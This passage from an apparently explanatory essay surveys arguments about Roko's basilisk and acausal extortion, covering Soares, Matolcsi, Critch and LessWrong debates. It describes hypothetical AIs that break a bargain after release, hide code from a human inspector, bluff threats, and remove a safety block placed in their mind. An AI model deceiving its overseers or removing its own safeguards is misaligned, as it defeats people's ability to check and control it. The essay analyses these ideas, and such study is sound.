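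Soares imagines a human who keeps such an AI locked up and offers to release it in exchange for half the universe. He thinks the AI would hack its way past her, but he sets this aside. She looks over its code without fully understanding it and estimates a 50% chance that it will keep the bargain. An average of a quarter of the universe sounds better than her alternatives, so she lets it out. Later the AI considers whether to give her half. It sees that she was guessing and would have made the same guess about an AI that was going to cheat her, so it keeps everything and gets twice as many paperclips as it would have by sharing.

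She might be somewhat able to tell good AIs from bad ones. Soares accepts that people would probably approve safe designs more often than dangerous ones, but says this is the wrong comparison. This AI cares whether, with its own code held fixed, her decision depended on whether that code would lead it to pay. The AI could even hide a component in a part of its mind that she can't read, so that it keeps its word only with partners clever enough to find the component.

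A human is protected from the basilisk if she can't tell an AI that would really punish her from one that is only pretending, but she also loses the chance to bargain with an AI if she can't tell an honest trader from a cheat.

Soares also considers the worry that, if the stakes are large, even a tiny chance that she saw the truth might be enough. He puts a single star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. An AI would not give up even that much unless it thought there was at least a comparable chance that her choice had depended on its own. Soares thinks a superintelligence could rule this out, since doing so takes only about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide. It could scan her brain, or observe that she had been looking at the wrong part of the code. He says this is a guess. If he is right, it helps with the problem that even slight responsiveness could make punishment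 worthwhile, because an AI could check each person for responsiveness first and would nearly always find none. It would then have a reason to study what people thought about its incentives, but would nearly always conclude that punishing them was not worthwhile.

Some people have hoped to threaten the AI instead. Humans who survive in some lucky future would run many copies of it and make them suffer if it had betrayed humanity. Soares answers that a logical decision maker refuses threats, because giving in would attract more of them. He adds that nobody can justify such a threat by saying it might work. It could move an agent like this only if the threatener were ready to carry it out knowing that doing so would achieve nothing. The same argument can be made against a superintelligence that hopes to frighten people in the past.

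### An offer from the future

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) replied that Soares had refuted only weak versions of the simulation argument. In Matolcsi's version, humans who succeed in building a safe superintelligence later spend a little of their wealth simulating worlds like ours in which a young AI has just taken over. The simulators give the AI ten real planets if it leaves the people on Earth alive and free and rewrites itself so that it will never harm them. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. Otherwise, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

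An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. Let *s* be the probability it assigns to being in one. If it values planets in proportion to their number, sparing the humans gains it 10*s* planets on average and loses it 1 − *s*, so sparing them is worthwhile when *s* is above 1/11, about 9%.

Soares had raised three objections to a similar proposal in the comments on his own essay. Humanity's failure might be so nearly certain that the worlds where it succeeds would have too few resources to secure even one star for the others. The survivors would have to guess what an AI in another world wanted, which might be gold obelisks instead of paperclips. They might also prefer to keep their planets for themselves. Matolcsi answers that success looks much more likely if one judges the odds from 200 years ago, that the simulators can see what the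 AI in front of them wants, and that at least some people would give up planets, as he promises to do himself.

He insists that this is an offer and not a threat, since the AI keeps a server even if it refuses. The distinction is less clear in a variant for AIs that care only about their own survival, where the simulators give an uncooperative AI at most a 25% chance of survival and otherwise turn it off. This is worse for the AI than being left running but better than never having been created, so whether it counts as a threat again depends on which alternative it is compared with.

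Soares's main point does not apply to Matolcsi's argument, because nobody has to read the AI's mind in advance. The simulators watch what it does and then reward it. Matolcsi says he published mainly to give a future AI evidence that people would make such offers. An AI that took this evidence seriously would be modelling what humans thought about its incentives, and would gain a reason to spare them. Soares still questions why simulators would reward kindness to humans, when they could just as well reward something else, such as filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of humans have at least as good a reason as anyone to simulate the Earth.

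## 2023 onwards: many possible AIs and their dealings with one another

Soares's question about corkscrews also applies to threats. If simulators could reward an AI for almost any behaviour, future AIs could punish people for almost any behaviour, and Roko's AI is only one of these possible AIs. The debate about the basilisk had mostly concerned one AI and one human. From 2023, writers paid more attention to how the many possible AIs would deal with one another, and what that would mean for a human thinking about one of them.

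### Norms in place of separate bargains

*Acausal normalcy* (2023), by the mathematician Andrew Critch, begins with a familiar story. Humanity simulates an alien civilisation, which is simulating humanity simulating it, and so on, until the two reach an agreement. Humanity might make paperclips that the aliens find beautiful, and in return the aliens would give some animals happy lives.

Critch thinks that such agreements are possible but that simulation is an inefficient way to reach them. Each side could instead write a short argument about the other, much as FairBot searches for a proof. He also thinks bargaining with one partner at a time is inefficient. A civilisation could work out what the others value overall and produce that, so that many reward it at once. Civilisations could also agree on norms and refuse certain kinds of trade.

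To show that this kind of reasoning need not go round in circles, Critch points to Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem. Let *x* be the statement that the members of a society uphold some norm, and read □ as "it checks out that". Suppose that they uphold the norm if it checks out that its checking out would be enough for them to uphold it. In symbols, this is □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. Six lines then show that they do uphold it:

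1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). This is true by logic alone.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). If *x* checks out, so does what follows from it in line 1.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is the assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*). The lines above prove line 4, so line 4 checks out.
6. *x*. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

No member has to simulate another. The lemma shows how agents could come to share a norm, but it doesn't determine which one. It holds for any *x*, so it would work equally well for a norm of threatening weaker beings.

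Critch's best guess is respect for boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. In a comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy*, he explained that boundaries are not just a matter of opinion, so someone reflecting on a norm about them can easily imagine many others reflecting on the same norm. One of his examples is that if a person lets someone else influence her beliefs, they should give her true and helpful ones. An AI that used her speculations about it to frighten her would presumably break this norm.

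A review posted under *Acausal normalcy* agreed that agents would mostly rely on abstract reasoning, but doubted much of the rest. The reviewer had seen little convincing mathematics from Critch about boundaries, and thought the proofs about FairBot were hard to extend beyond toy games. The reviewer also wrote that human morality may reflect peculiarities of life on Earth, and that, for all anyone knows, most civilisations have a norm against logarithmic spirals. Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey norms shared across civilisations.

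### How closely an AI would model one person

An AI that follows a norm about boundaries needs to know that humans have boundaries, but not what any particular human thought about the AI. The basilisk needs far more information, because to punish the right people it has to find out who worked out the threat, who refused, and whether their refusal depended on its policy. If Critch is right about how agents reach agreements, most of their reasoning would treat a human as a member of a broad class and would rarely include a detailed model of that person.

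This claim is about efficiency, so it allows exceptions. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy thought it quite likely that somebody would run some simulations for acausal trade, even if most acausal trade worked in other ways. An AI might also model individuals for unrelated reasons, as a historian does.

Short arguments also have a drawback for someone who hoped her limited brain would protect her, because she can follow a short argument about a superintelligence even though she can't simulate one. A worried commenter on Raemon's post *Worrying less about acausal extortion* said that Critch's move from simulation to argument made the idea a bit scarier. The worry is reasonable, but someone who follows a short argument will most likely learn what agents in general tend to do. She would still need to know whether a particular AI would carry out a threat or only benefit from her belief in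 it.

### Two rivals

Around the beginning of 2026, someone on LessWrong asked for a single clear argument that acausal extortion doesn't work. The user interstice replied with a hypothetical in which AI A punishes people who did not help create it, while AI B, which hates A, punishes those who helped. A human who considers both can't tell which demand to meet. Another participant added an AI that punishes people for wasting time on such questions, and one that rewards them for it with unlimited free ice cream. The argument resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, that a different god might punish the belief the first one rewards.

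Made-up numbers can illustrate this. Let P(A) be the probability that A comes to exist and punishes her if she doesn't help A, and let P(B) be the probability that B comes to exist and punishes her if she helps A. Suppose the burden of helping counts as 1 and either punishment counts as 1,000.

| P(A) | P(B) | Average loss if she helps A | Average loss if she doesn't | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
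| 1% | 1% | 11 | 10 | Don't help |
| 1% | 0.95% | 10.5 | 10 | Don't help |
| 1% | 0.5% | 6 | 10 | Help |
| 0.5% | 1% | 11 | 5 | Don't help |

In the first row, the threats cancel, and she avoids the burden of helping. In the second, A's threat is slightly more likely, but not by enough to matter. In the third, the difference is large enough to matter. Helping is the better choice when P(A) − P(B) is greater than the burden divided by the punishment, which here is a tenth of a percentage point.

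The threats may well balance exactly if she has no idea which is more likely, because the relevant figures are her own estimates. For instance, if she thinks P(A) is equally likely to be half a percentage point above P(B) or half a point below it, the average difference is zero. The dispute is therefore about whether she has any good reason to think A's threat is more likely.

Cancelling doesn't make her safe, since in the first row she faces a 1% chance of punishment whatever she does. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, an earlier question on LessWrong, rejects the many-gods reply for this reason, complaining that it merely concludes that she will be tortured either way. This would be a good objection if the AIs' policies were fixed. But each AI needs a reason to punish her, and the other AI's threat can remove it. Suppose that she somehow knows both policies, and that A and B are equally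 likely to exist:

| | B ignores people who helped A | B punishes people who helped A |
|---|---|---|
| A punishes refusal | She helps A | She refuses, and A bears the cost of punishing her |
| A lets refusal go | She refuses, and nobody punishes her | She refuses, and nobody punishes her |

If A threatens her, B does better to threaten her too, because the threat stops her from helping A, and B never has to carry it out. Once B threatens her, A does better not to punish her for refusing. If neither AI randomises, the only stable pair of policies is the one at the bottom right, and neither AI punishes her. But if A is clearly more likely to exist than B, she helps A despite B's threat, so B gains nothing by making it.

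In reality she knows neither policy, which makes A's position worse. As interstice argued, threatening people is pointless if they have no idea what the threatener wants them to do.

### Reasons the threats might not cancel

The person who asked the question thought Roko's version was more likely than its rivals because it is a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, gives the example of two people who have to meet in Paris but have not arranged where or when, and expects most people to guess the Eiffel Tower at noon. Far more people have heard of the basilisk than of an AI that punishes its helpers, so an AI that wanted to influence people might do best to adopt the threat they already imagine.

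In reply, interstice said that what seems obvious to largely clueless humans would have very little effect on which AI comes to exist, and that nobody knows what superintelligences would treat as a focal point. The Paris example supports the second point. A commenter who had lived there most of their life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. Google's Gemini model suggested the Eiffel Tower when the commenter asked in English and Notre-Dame when they asked in French.

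The questioner conceded the first point but said that a focal point could still affect what an AI chooses to do once it exists. This is possible, but a focal point's fame alone doesn't give the AI a reason to punish anyone, because that fame frightens people whatever the AI's policy is.

The questioner also argued that nearly any AI would want to exist, whatever else it wanted. Nobody can predict the exact moves of Stockfish, a superhuman chess program, but a beginner who knows the rules can predict that it will usually value a queen above a pawn. Similarly, a human might predict a superintelligence's broad aims without understanding its mind. According to interstice, the comparison failed because people have a good theory of chess and long experience of it, but neither for acausal trade. The prediction that an AI would want to exist seems fair to me, but it does not show that threatening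 people in the past is a good way to achieve that aim.

AIs that all want to exist also have opposing interests, because making one more likely makes another less likely. The questioner suggested that a slightly altered superintelligence might regard itself as almost the same being, as a person does after losing a brain cell. interstice replied that an AI has no reason to threaten a human who can alter it only slightly. The questioner answered that the AI might care about tiny changes in its chance of controlling the universe. interstice said that whichever AI stood to lose that chance would care too, so their threats would again oppose each other.

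The questioner's best reply was that the AIs might not compete at all. Those that don't care about humans could agree to act as a group and extort people for their common benefit. Their goals also don't have to come in opposing pairs. An AI that wants to fill the universe with spherical water planets is unlikely to have a rival with exactly the opposite goal, and AIs that originate on Earth may have similar values.

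Here interstice saw no reason to expect AIs that don't care about humans to form an alliance, since they probably differ from each other as much as they differ from AIs that do care. Values close to human ones might even be the most common kind. Suppose that one attempt in five produces an AI with such values, and the rest are spread evenly over 1,000 other goals, giving each a probability of only 0.08%. If all 1,000 kinds of AI acted together, they would outweigh the friendly ones by four to one, but each would have to spend resources punishing people for the sake of AIs with other goals. As a group, they would also gain nothing from a human who merely made one of them more likely at another's expense.

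Giving in may create opposing threats. If a person is known to obey the AIs most inclined to extort her, interstice argued, others gain a reason to extort her in the opposite direction. This is B's position in the second table, and it supports a policy of refusal.

Participants disagreed widely about how much her choice could matter. One estimated that her actions would change her chance of being resurrected and tortured by about one in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100. That estimate assumed that enough of her brain state would survive, and that an AI would find it worthwhile to simulate her and would then torture her in particular. The questioner thought the difference was almost certainly more than one in 1,000. Neither figure rests on a calculation that others could check, and if the punishment were severe enough, even the smaller one might not justify ignoring the threat. The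 questioner still has no reason to think that obeying would make the punishment less likely.

### Norms that leave humans out

Even if advanced AIs had a norm against extortion, it might protect only them. The questioner pointed out that people kill microbes with soap without hesitation. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* raised a similar possibility, that humans are not advanced enough to count, and added that humans' treatment of animals may already have marked them as defectors whom others may treat badly in return.

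In a 2026 essay, Critch imagines asking members of every successful civilisation whether some behaviour is good or bad, when they all know that they are all trying to give the most common answer. He argues that they would converge on answers with short, general justifications. For example, they would agree that stealing is bad, because any civilisation needs some stable expectations about who controls what. By the same method, he concludes that it is bad to threaten another civilisation to take its resources, or to permanently rule out cooperating with a class of beings, such as humans.

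These claims are about what agents would answer, and an agent can know the answer without acting on it. Critch grew up near communities where everyone would have said the accepted view was against premarital sex, though most people were having it. He says such norms won't necessarily control AIs.

Commenters doubted that the norms would extend to the weak. Wei Dai observed that he constantly shuts down his coding agents and takes back their resources, and that a civilisation of AIs organised like this might approve of stealing or never think about it. Another commenter saw why beings of roughly similar power would need norms, but wanted a stronger reason to think the norms cover grass. Critch answered that grass matters very little, but still matters. When someone proposed that exploiting powerless beings would be judged good, Critch replied that any being might become powerless one day and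 would then want protection. He was less confident of this than of the norm against stealing.

The doubts are serious, and interstice's hope that some AIs would value the welfare of all beings doesn't remove them. But excluding humans from a norm gives an AI no motive to extort them. People don't threaten microbes, because microbes would not respond to a threat. The questioner suggested that AIs might exclude humans for being feeble and unable to verify their own general intelligence, but neither trait gives an AI a reason to threaten them. Carrying out a threat would still be pointless if humans can't tell a real threat from a bluff. An AI might still harm people for other reasons, such as wanting their resources, but for that it would not need to know what they had thought about it.

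### Imagining an AI

Raemon points out that vaguely imagining an AI is not the same as simulating one. This is a strong argument against deals that depend on simulation, but a weaker one against deals that depend on short proofs, which Raemon also discusses. Raemon doubts that humans can take part in such dealings yet, and compares humanity among distant superintelligences to a child in a room full of adults, some of them friendly, who have their own laws and relationships.

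*Is acausal extortion possible?* tries to get round the difficulty of simulating a superintelligence by replacing the AI with an alien who controls an obedient one. The alien's mind might be simple enough for a human to model. The alien orders its AI to run a huge number of simulations of her and torture them unless she does what it wants. Since she may be one of the simulations, she has a reason to obey. The post argues that on the many-worlds interpretation such an alien certainly exists somewhere, but by the same reasoning, so do aliens with the opposite demand. The post replies that aliens probably share some practical goals, so their demands would not be random, but it doesn't say what they would want from her. Even if the alien's mind is simpler, she still can't tell whether it would carry out its threat.

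Raemon also observes that more argument seldom helps people distressed by the idea. They answer each explanation with a case it did not cover, or worry that they have misunderstood it, which keeps the anxiety going. Raemon suggests sleeping, exercising, spending time with friends and finding another interesting subject to think about, and seeing a therapist or psychiatrist if the thoughts persist. Raemon admits to not knowing what works, having never watched anyone go from very worried to not worried. However, Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and live ordinary lives without fearing extortion.

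### When both sides are advanced AIs

The first commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was quite worried about what happens after people develop advanced AI, whether or not it shares human values. The argument that extortion doesn't work on humans would then no longer apply, because two AIs might be able to inspect each other's code, or prove things about it, and so distinguish a real threat from a bluff. In the earlier model, a target that recognised 99% of real punishers and mistook 1% of bluffers for real ones would have a discernment of 98 percentage points, and carrying out threats could easily be worthwhile.

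An AI that cared about people could become a target too, since another AI could threaten to harm them. But AIs that can extort each other have a reason to agree not to. Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off than if nobody had made it, and interstice thought this might lead to a general norm against extortion. The commenter under Raemon's post was less hopeful, and thought that fully understanding the issue depends on philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help.

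## The latest exchange: would a superintelligence study how its makers reason about it?

Horosphere, who had asked LessWrong for a single clear argument against acausal extortion, later wrote that nobody had really supplied one. On 26 April 2026, Horosphere published a follow-up, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, which had a score of −8 when LessWrong listed it among the links to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. The post tries to fill the main gap in Roko's argument by claiming that a human doesn't need to understand a superintelligence to predict what it will do to her, because both can follow the same short argument.

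Horosphere had asked for a reason more persuasive than the usual ones for refusing Pascal's mugger, a stranger who asks Pascal for his money and promises him 1,000 quadrillion years of happiness in return. A reward that large seems to justify paying even if the promise is almost certainly false. One participant in the thread replied that the stranger might equally be a malevolent being who would curse Pascal for paying. Horosphere thought the basilisk was different, because people actually expect somebody to build a superintelligence, and it would probably want to exist. The post adds that it would come from the same planet as the people it threatened, perhaps within a few decades. These are fair differences, but they affect how likely the AI is to exist, and the dispute is mostly about whether it would punish anyone.

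The post also drops Roko's assumption that the AI is benevolent. Its AI can have almost any goal that it could pursue better by existing, so Yudkowsky's objection that a benevolent AI would not torture people no longer applies. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A superintelligence would probably consider ideas that might have influenced the people who made it.
2. One such idea is that it might benefit from punishing people who chose not to help create it.
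3. To work out whether it would benefit, the AI has to imagine the humans, and the humans have to imagine the AI.
4. If both sides conclude that it would, their conclusion makes itself true. If both conclude that it wouldn't, the same might happen.
5. Many people find the basilisk deeply disturbing even after hearing the counterarguments, and some will probably act on their fear. So "yes" is the likelier answer.

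The first two steps are plausible, since a superintelligence could consider a great many ideas with little effort. The third is true in a weak sense, but the two acts of imagining are very different. The AI may be able to reconstruct much of what a person thought, while the person can only guess at what the AI will think. The argument needs the fourth and fifth steps to get from this unequal relationship to an incentive.

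### An answer that confirms itself

The fourth step is strongest if the AI and the humans must reach the same conclusion. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the AI gains 1,000 if a person helps and loses 1 if it punishes her. If everyone concludes "yes", 1% of people help and the AI punishes the rest, so it gains 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1 = 9.01 per person. If everyone concludes "no", nobody helps and the AI gains nothing. An AI whose reasoning determined which conclusion everyone reached would therefore prefer "yes".

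If that 1% would have helped out of fear whatever the AI concluded, the AI would do better to punish nobody. The argument therefore depends on whether the human's conclusion has to match the AI's, which we can't tell from how many people are frightened.

A fear is self-fulfilling only when acting on it makes the feared event more likely. In a bank run, depositors who expect their bank to fail withdraw their money, which can make it fail, and the more depositors do this, the more likely failure becomes. People who fear the basilisk might make a superintelligence more likely by helping to build it, but their help doesn't make it more likely to punish the people who refused.

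People's differing reactions are another problem for the fifth step. If humans and the AI reach their answers by the same reasoning, they should all reach the same answer, yet some people are terrified and others are unmoved. At least one of these groups is not reasoning as the AI would. The post begins by observing that LessWrong users seem to agree that acausal extortion doesn't work on humans. If counting people were a good way to find out what answer the shared reasoning gives, that agreement would be evidence that the answer is "no".

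Horosphere could reply that the frightened people matter because they will act, whether or not they are right. Their fear would then affect how much help the AI gets, but this reply gives up the idea that their fear reveals what the AI will do. A commenter under *Is acausal extortion possible?* had already called giving in to an imagined extorter "merely a testament to the power of human imagination". This seems right unless the person's imagination is somehow connected to the AI's actual policy.

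The post also compares people thinking about the basilisk to players in a prisoner's dilemma. They would all be better off if everyone refused, because the AI would then gain nothing by threatening them, but each is afraid to refuse while others give in. But in a prisoner's dilemma, the payoff table guarantees that defecting benefits the defector. Giving in to the basilisk benefits a person only if the AI would punish her for refusing and spare her for helping, which is what the argument is supposed to establish.

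The post also considers that torturing people, besides using computing power, might provoke an attack by a friendly superintelligence elsewhere. If the AI expected to lose an average of one millionth of its territory this way, punishment would be worthwhile only if it increased the share of possible worlds in which the AI exists by at least as much. Horosphere finds it very plausible that punishment could do this, but doesn't estimate the increase.

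### Whether the AI would notice such people

One participant in the thread thought that a superintelligence would have no reason to single out any human. The participant argued that anyone who wants to trade acausally has to consider every being they can conceive of, and put the number of possibilities on each side at a "modest" 10¹⁰⁰. If each side picked a partner at random from that many, the chance that they would pick each other would be 10⁻²⁰⁰. The participant concluded that the expected gain wouldn't justify even an attojoule (10⁻¹⁸ joules) of thought.

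Horosphere answered that the possibilities are not equally likely, because the AI would be on the same planet as her. It might also treat most people who think about the basilisk as equivalent, so it wouldn't have to pick out one mind from all possible minds. The participant objected that an AI on the same planet is causally connected to her, so the word "acausal" doesn't apply, but that objection is about terminology. The participant's numbers are a good reason not to worry about aliens in another universe, but Horosphere's argument is stronger for an AI built on Earth, which could read what people wrote.

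A superintelligence might also have its own reasons to study its makers. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* discusses a safeguard, suggested by Yudkowsky, that would stop an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI in the essay has a narrow task, such as putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. It is a little smarter than its creators and cares about humans, but it can't assume that the beings instructing it are those humans. When it notices the block in its mind, it suspects that an alien superintelligence put the block there and is posing as humanity, so it removes the block to check.

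This is a single imagined scenario, and the essay presents it as one. But it illustrates how an AI could think hard about its makers, and about other minds that might be imitating them, without planning to punish anyone. An AI that cares about people could have as much reason to model them as one that doesn't.

The post proposes three levels at which the AI might look for people to punish:

| Level | What the AI does | What it could learn |
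|---|---|---|
| Low | It examines the planet and perhaps searches the internet for people who considered the basilisk and defied it. | What particular people wrote and did |
| Medium | It simulates roughly average human minds having the same thoughts, using data about real people. | How people of that kind usually react |
| High | It simulates whole classes of people, or even aliens, in similar positions. | How beings in that position tend to reason |

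After searching at these levels, the AI would torture simulations of the beings it had found.

The low level is the most realistic, and the only one that reliably identifies individuals. One participant said Horosphere had made this easier by posting about the subject online. But records mostly cover what people said and did, and the AI also needs to know why. The higher levels need less information about any one person, because a simulation only has to be good enough that the simulated mind can't tell it's simulated. Horosphere wondered about being an imperfect simulation of someone else. The drawback for a punisher is that an average mind is not the person who refused. If someone helped but most people like her didn't, an AI working from averages could still punish a simulation resembling her, which would give her less reason to help.

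The AI could use the medium level to test whether a person's choice depends on what the AI will later do. It could simulate a reader in 2010 twice, once in a world that will end up with a punishing AI and once in one that will end up with a lenient AI. Nothing from either AI reaches her before she decides, so if everything else is the same, she makes the same choice both times. A defender of logical decision theory would object that this tests only for physical influence. On that theory, the AI should ask what she would have done if its own decision procedure had given a different answer, and her choice would differ only if something in her head was following the same procedure.

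One participant in the thread said that no arrow in a causal diagram leads from an imagined blackmailer to a person's behaviour. Another replied that if the AI reasons about the person correctly, her acts determine what it concludes. Both statements are true, but only the first is about the influence the threat needs, which runs from the AI to the person. A more accurate model of her makes the AI's beliefs depend more closely on her conduct. The AI has a reason to punish her only if her conduct depends on its policy, and modelling her more accurately can't bring that about.

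### Whether a rough idea of the AI is enough

Another participant repeated Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence would rather be believed than carry out a threat, and added that a person would be at risk only if she had thought about the subject in enough detail for her work to look like mathematics. She would have to have worked through a specific AI design, including how the design accounts for her ability to model the AI's model of her. Loose philosophising would fall far short of this, and the participant argued that the AI would know that.

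Horosphere worried that she might not need such a detailed model, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had suggested cooperating with a paperclip-making AI from another universe in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. If a rough model is enough for cooperation, Horosphere argued, it might also be enough for blackmail. The example supports this less than Horosphere wants, because players who cooperate both benefit if they can check on each other, whereas a blackmailer does better if its target can't check on it.

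The same participant recalled an earlier argument in which someone asked whether the AI could really push the chance that punishment would be worthwhile below something like 1 in 10²⁴, and Soares replied, "Flatly: yes." This report is second-hand. In his own essay, Soares applied that number to an AI deciding whether to share a single star system, and he called his view a guess.

Horosphere's main reply is that a human needs to understand only the small part of the AI's mind that makes this decision. The norms that Critch expects advanced civilisations to share also require only a simple understanding of other minds. Horosphere suggests that if simple reasoning is enough to discover a norm, it should be enough to discover a threat.

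The comparison leaves out what each party wants the other to know. General reasoning is much better at finding rules that everyone wants to be obvious than at exposing a bluff. A visitor to an unfamiliar country can guess that everyone drives on the same side of the road, because every driver benefits from being predictable. But she can't work out by similar reasoning whether a parked police car has an officer in it, because the police benefit if drivers slow down for an empty one.

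### Running an argument without acting on it

The strongest test of Horosphere's reply is an AI that follows the argument for punishment in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the result. It helps to write the argument as a small program. Call it ARGUE, and suppose that it takes the premises of the basilisk and returns "punish". Call the program that controls the AI's conduct ACT. Two AIs might use ARGUE differently:

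| | What ARGUE returns | What ACT does | What a human who runs ARGUE concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys the argument | "Punish" | Punishes her if she refuses | The AI will punish her |
| AI that ignores the argument | "Punish" | Leaves her alone | The AI will punish her |

The human shares a computation with both AIs, just as Yudkowsky's calculators on Mars and Venus share one. But someone can know that the Mars calculator shows 56,088 without knowing what its owner will do with the number. Similarly, the human's conclusion depends on ARGUE, so reaching it doesn't show whether she will suffer, which depends on ACT.

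The post makes three attempts to close this gap. One is that a human could recognise the trick only if she understood that the sealed-off thought doesn't control the AI's behaviour, which would defeat the thought's purpose. This is true, but as long as she doesn't recognise the trick, an AI that ignores the argument gets whatever help her fear produces without using any resources on punishment.

Another suggestion is that a superintelligence might be unable even to consider torturing humans without being logically connected to a human who has the same thought. Such a connection may exist, but it doesn't oblige the AI to act on the idea. A historian of astronomy can work through Ptolemy's calculations without coming to believe that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. The AI needs the same ability for higher-order modelling, because to understand why someone feared it, it has to follow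 her reasoning without automatically adopting her conclusion. If following an argument forced the AI to act on it, modelling two people who disagreed would force it to do two incompatible things.

The third and most serious attempt is Horosphere's claim that an AI using a logical decision theory could not ignore a sound argument, so if it can ignore ARGUE, the human was wrong to trust ARGUE. But she still can't tell whether ARGUE contains a mistake. To be sound, ARGUE has to cover the moment when the AI considers ignoring it, and show that ignoring it would be worse for the AI. Ignoring it would be worse only if people like her would then have been less likely to help. So she would need to establish that her own conclusion depends on ACT, and she can't do that by running ARGUE again.

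A commenter under the post suggested investigating acausal blackmail by writing out a program that reasons itself into being blackmailed, then checking whether each step is rational. Horosphere gave two reasons for not having done this. The first was that the answer depends on the proportion of possible worlds of each kind, so no single world can settle the question. The second was that Horosphere didn't want to become more entangled in the argument, which is understandable in someone who is frightened. But a program with two or three possible AIs would at least show which assumption produces the threat. In the example above, it is the assumption that ACT obeys ARGUE.

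### Which decision theory the AI would adopt

All this matters only if the AI cares about acausal influence on the past, and a participant called tailcalled doubted that it would. Many people expect AIs with very different goals to converge on some of the same means, such as acquiring resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* quotes tailcalled as saying that acausal dealing is not convergent in the usual sense. According to tailcalled, an AI may have good reason to turn itself into an agent that makes acausal deals, but only for "deals that start in the future relative to where you're deciding from".

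Soares and Fallenstein had made much the same point about causal agents that rewrite themselves, and Newcomb's problem shows why. Suppose a reliable predictor scans an agent on Monday and fills or empties box B, one of a pair of boxes. On Tuesday, the agent can rewrite itself. On Wednesday, the predictor scans it again and prepares a second pair, and on Thursday the agent chooses from both pairs.

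| Agent | Winnings from Monday's boxes | Winnings from Wednesday's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT throughout | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Follows CDT, but rewrites itself on Tuesday | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Follows timeless decision theory throughout | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

On Tuesday, the causal agent can still affect Wednesday's prediction, so it makes itself take only box B from the second pair. It doesn't make itself take only one of Monday's boxes, because Monday's prediction has already been made and it would expect to lose $1,000 and gain nothing. People who lived before the AI are like Monday's predictor, since the AI can't affect predictions they have already made.

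Horosphere named this hybrid a "Past Causal Future Timeless" agent and gave two reasons to expect a fully timeless one instead. The first was that the AI might have learned timeless decision theory before it became superintelligent, and would then have no reason to switch to the hybrid. Tailcalled replied that learning about a theory is not the same as becoming an agent that follows it. A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* made the same point about humans, who can understand a decision theory deeply without implementing it. Horosphere's second reason was that a causal superintelligence might realise that it could exist in a larger share of possible worlds by using acausal blackmail. Tailcalled replied that a CDT agent doesn't reason about possible worlds in that way.

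This second reply is correct. A causal agent may well believe in the other branches of reality that the many-worlds interpretation describes, but it doesn't believe that its present act changes how many of them contain it. Timeless decision theory instead considers what would have happened if the agent's decision procedure had given a different answer. An AI could accept the many-worlds interpretation and still treat the past as fixed.

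Horosphere also asked what process would produce hybrid agents without producing timeless ones just as readily, since timeless agents do at least as well. The table partly supports this, because the timeless agent wins the most money. But a causal agent's decision to rewrite itself is such a process, because on Tuesday the agent considers what it can still change, not the totals in the table. Horosphere's example of a universe in which time loops back on itself doesn't help much. As tailcalled observed, people don't seem to live in one, so AI designers have little reason to prepare for it.

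So tailcalled has the better argument about an AI that starts out reasoning causally, but it is less clear whether an AI will start out that way. Developers might train one to take a single box, or it might pick up the habit from people who do. And tailcalled accepted that an AI could approve of its own timeless reasoning and be highly effective, claiming only that this doesn't happen by default, "without someone putting it in there". Even an AI that cared about its influence on the past would gain nothing by punishing people whose conduct didn't depend on its policy.

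There is a little evidence about existing AI systems. In 2024, Oesterheld and four colleagues published a set of written questions about Newcomb-like problems and tested a range of language models on them. Some questions had answers that all decision theorists would accept, and tested whether a model could reason about such problems. Others covered matters on which decision theorists disagree, and were used to identify the model's attitude. Attitudes varied considerably between models but were fairly consistent across different kinds of questions. Models that did better on the ability questions tended to favour evidential decision theory.

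That trend is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would reason. The models learned from human writing, including arguments about Newcomb's problem, and a model's answer to a puzzle may not match how it would act with something at stake. The models tested are also now well behind the best ones. Even if the trend did continue, it would barely support the basilisk argument, because an evidential AI that already knows who refused to help has no more reason to punish them than a causal AI does.

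### The human in the predictor's place

Horosphere's fear rests largely on the analogy that casts the human as Newcomb's predictor and the AI as the player. Her involuntary thoughts about the AI correspond to the predictor's simulation of the player. If the same decision procedure runs in her thoughts and in the AI, the AI's choice determines what she predicted, just as the player's choice determines what is in box B. Horosphere admits that a human is a much worse predictor, but doesn't see why that should rule out the threat.

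The analogy has some force, because even a predictor barely better than chance can make taking one box worthwhile. But someone who fears every possible superintelligence is like the lazy predictor that always guesses "only box B", because she would expect punishment from a lenient AI too.

The post also mentions a popular argument for taking only one box, which doesn't carry over to the basilisk either. If the predictor works by simulating the player, the player can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty, so even a causal decision maker has a reason to take only that box. For this to work in the basilisk, the AI would have to wonder whether it existed only in the mind of a LessWrong reader. A superintelligence could presumably settle that by doing something no human can do mentally, such as multiplying two thousand-digit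 numbers in an instant.

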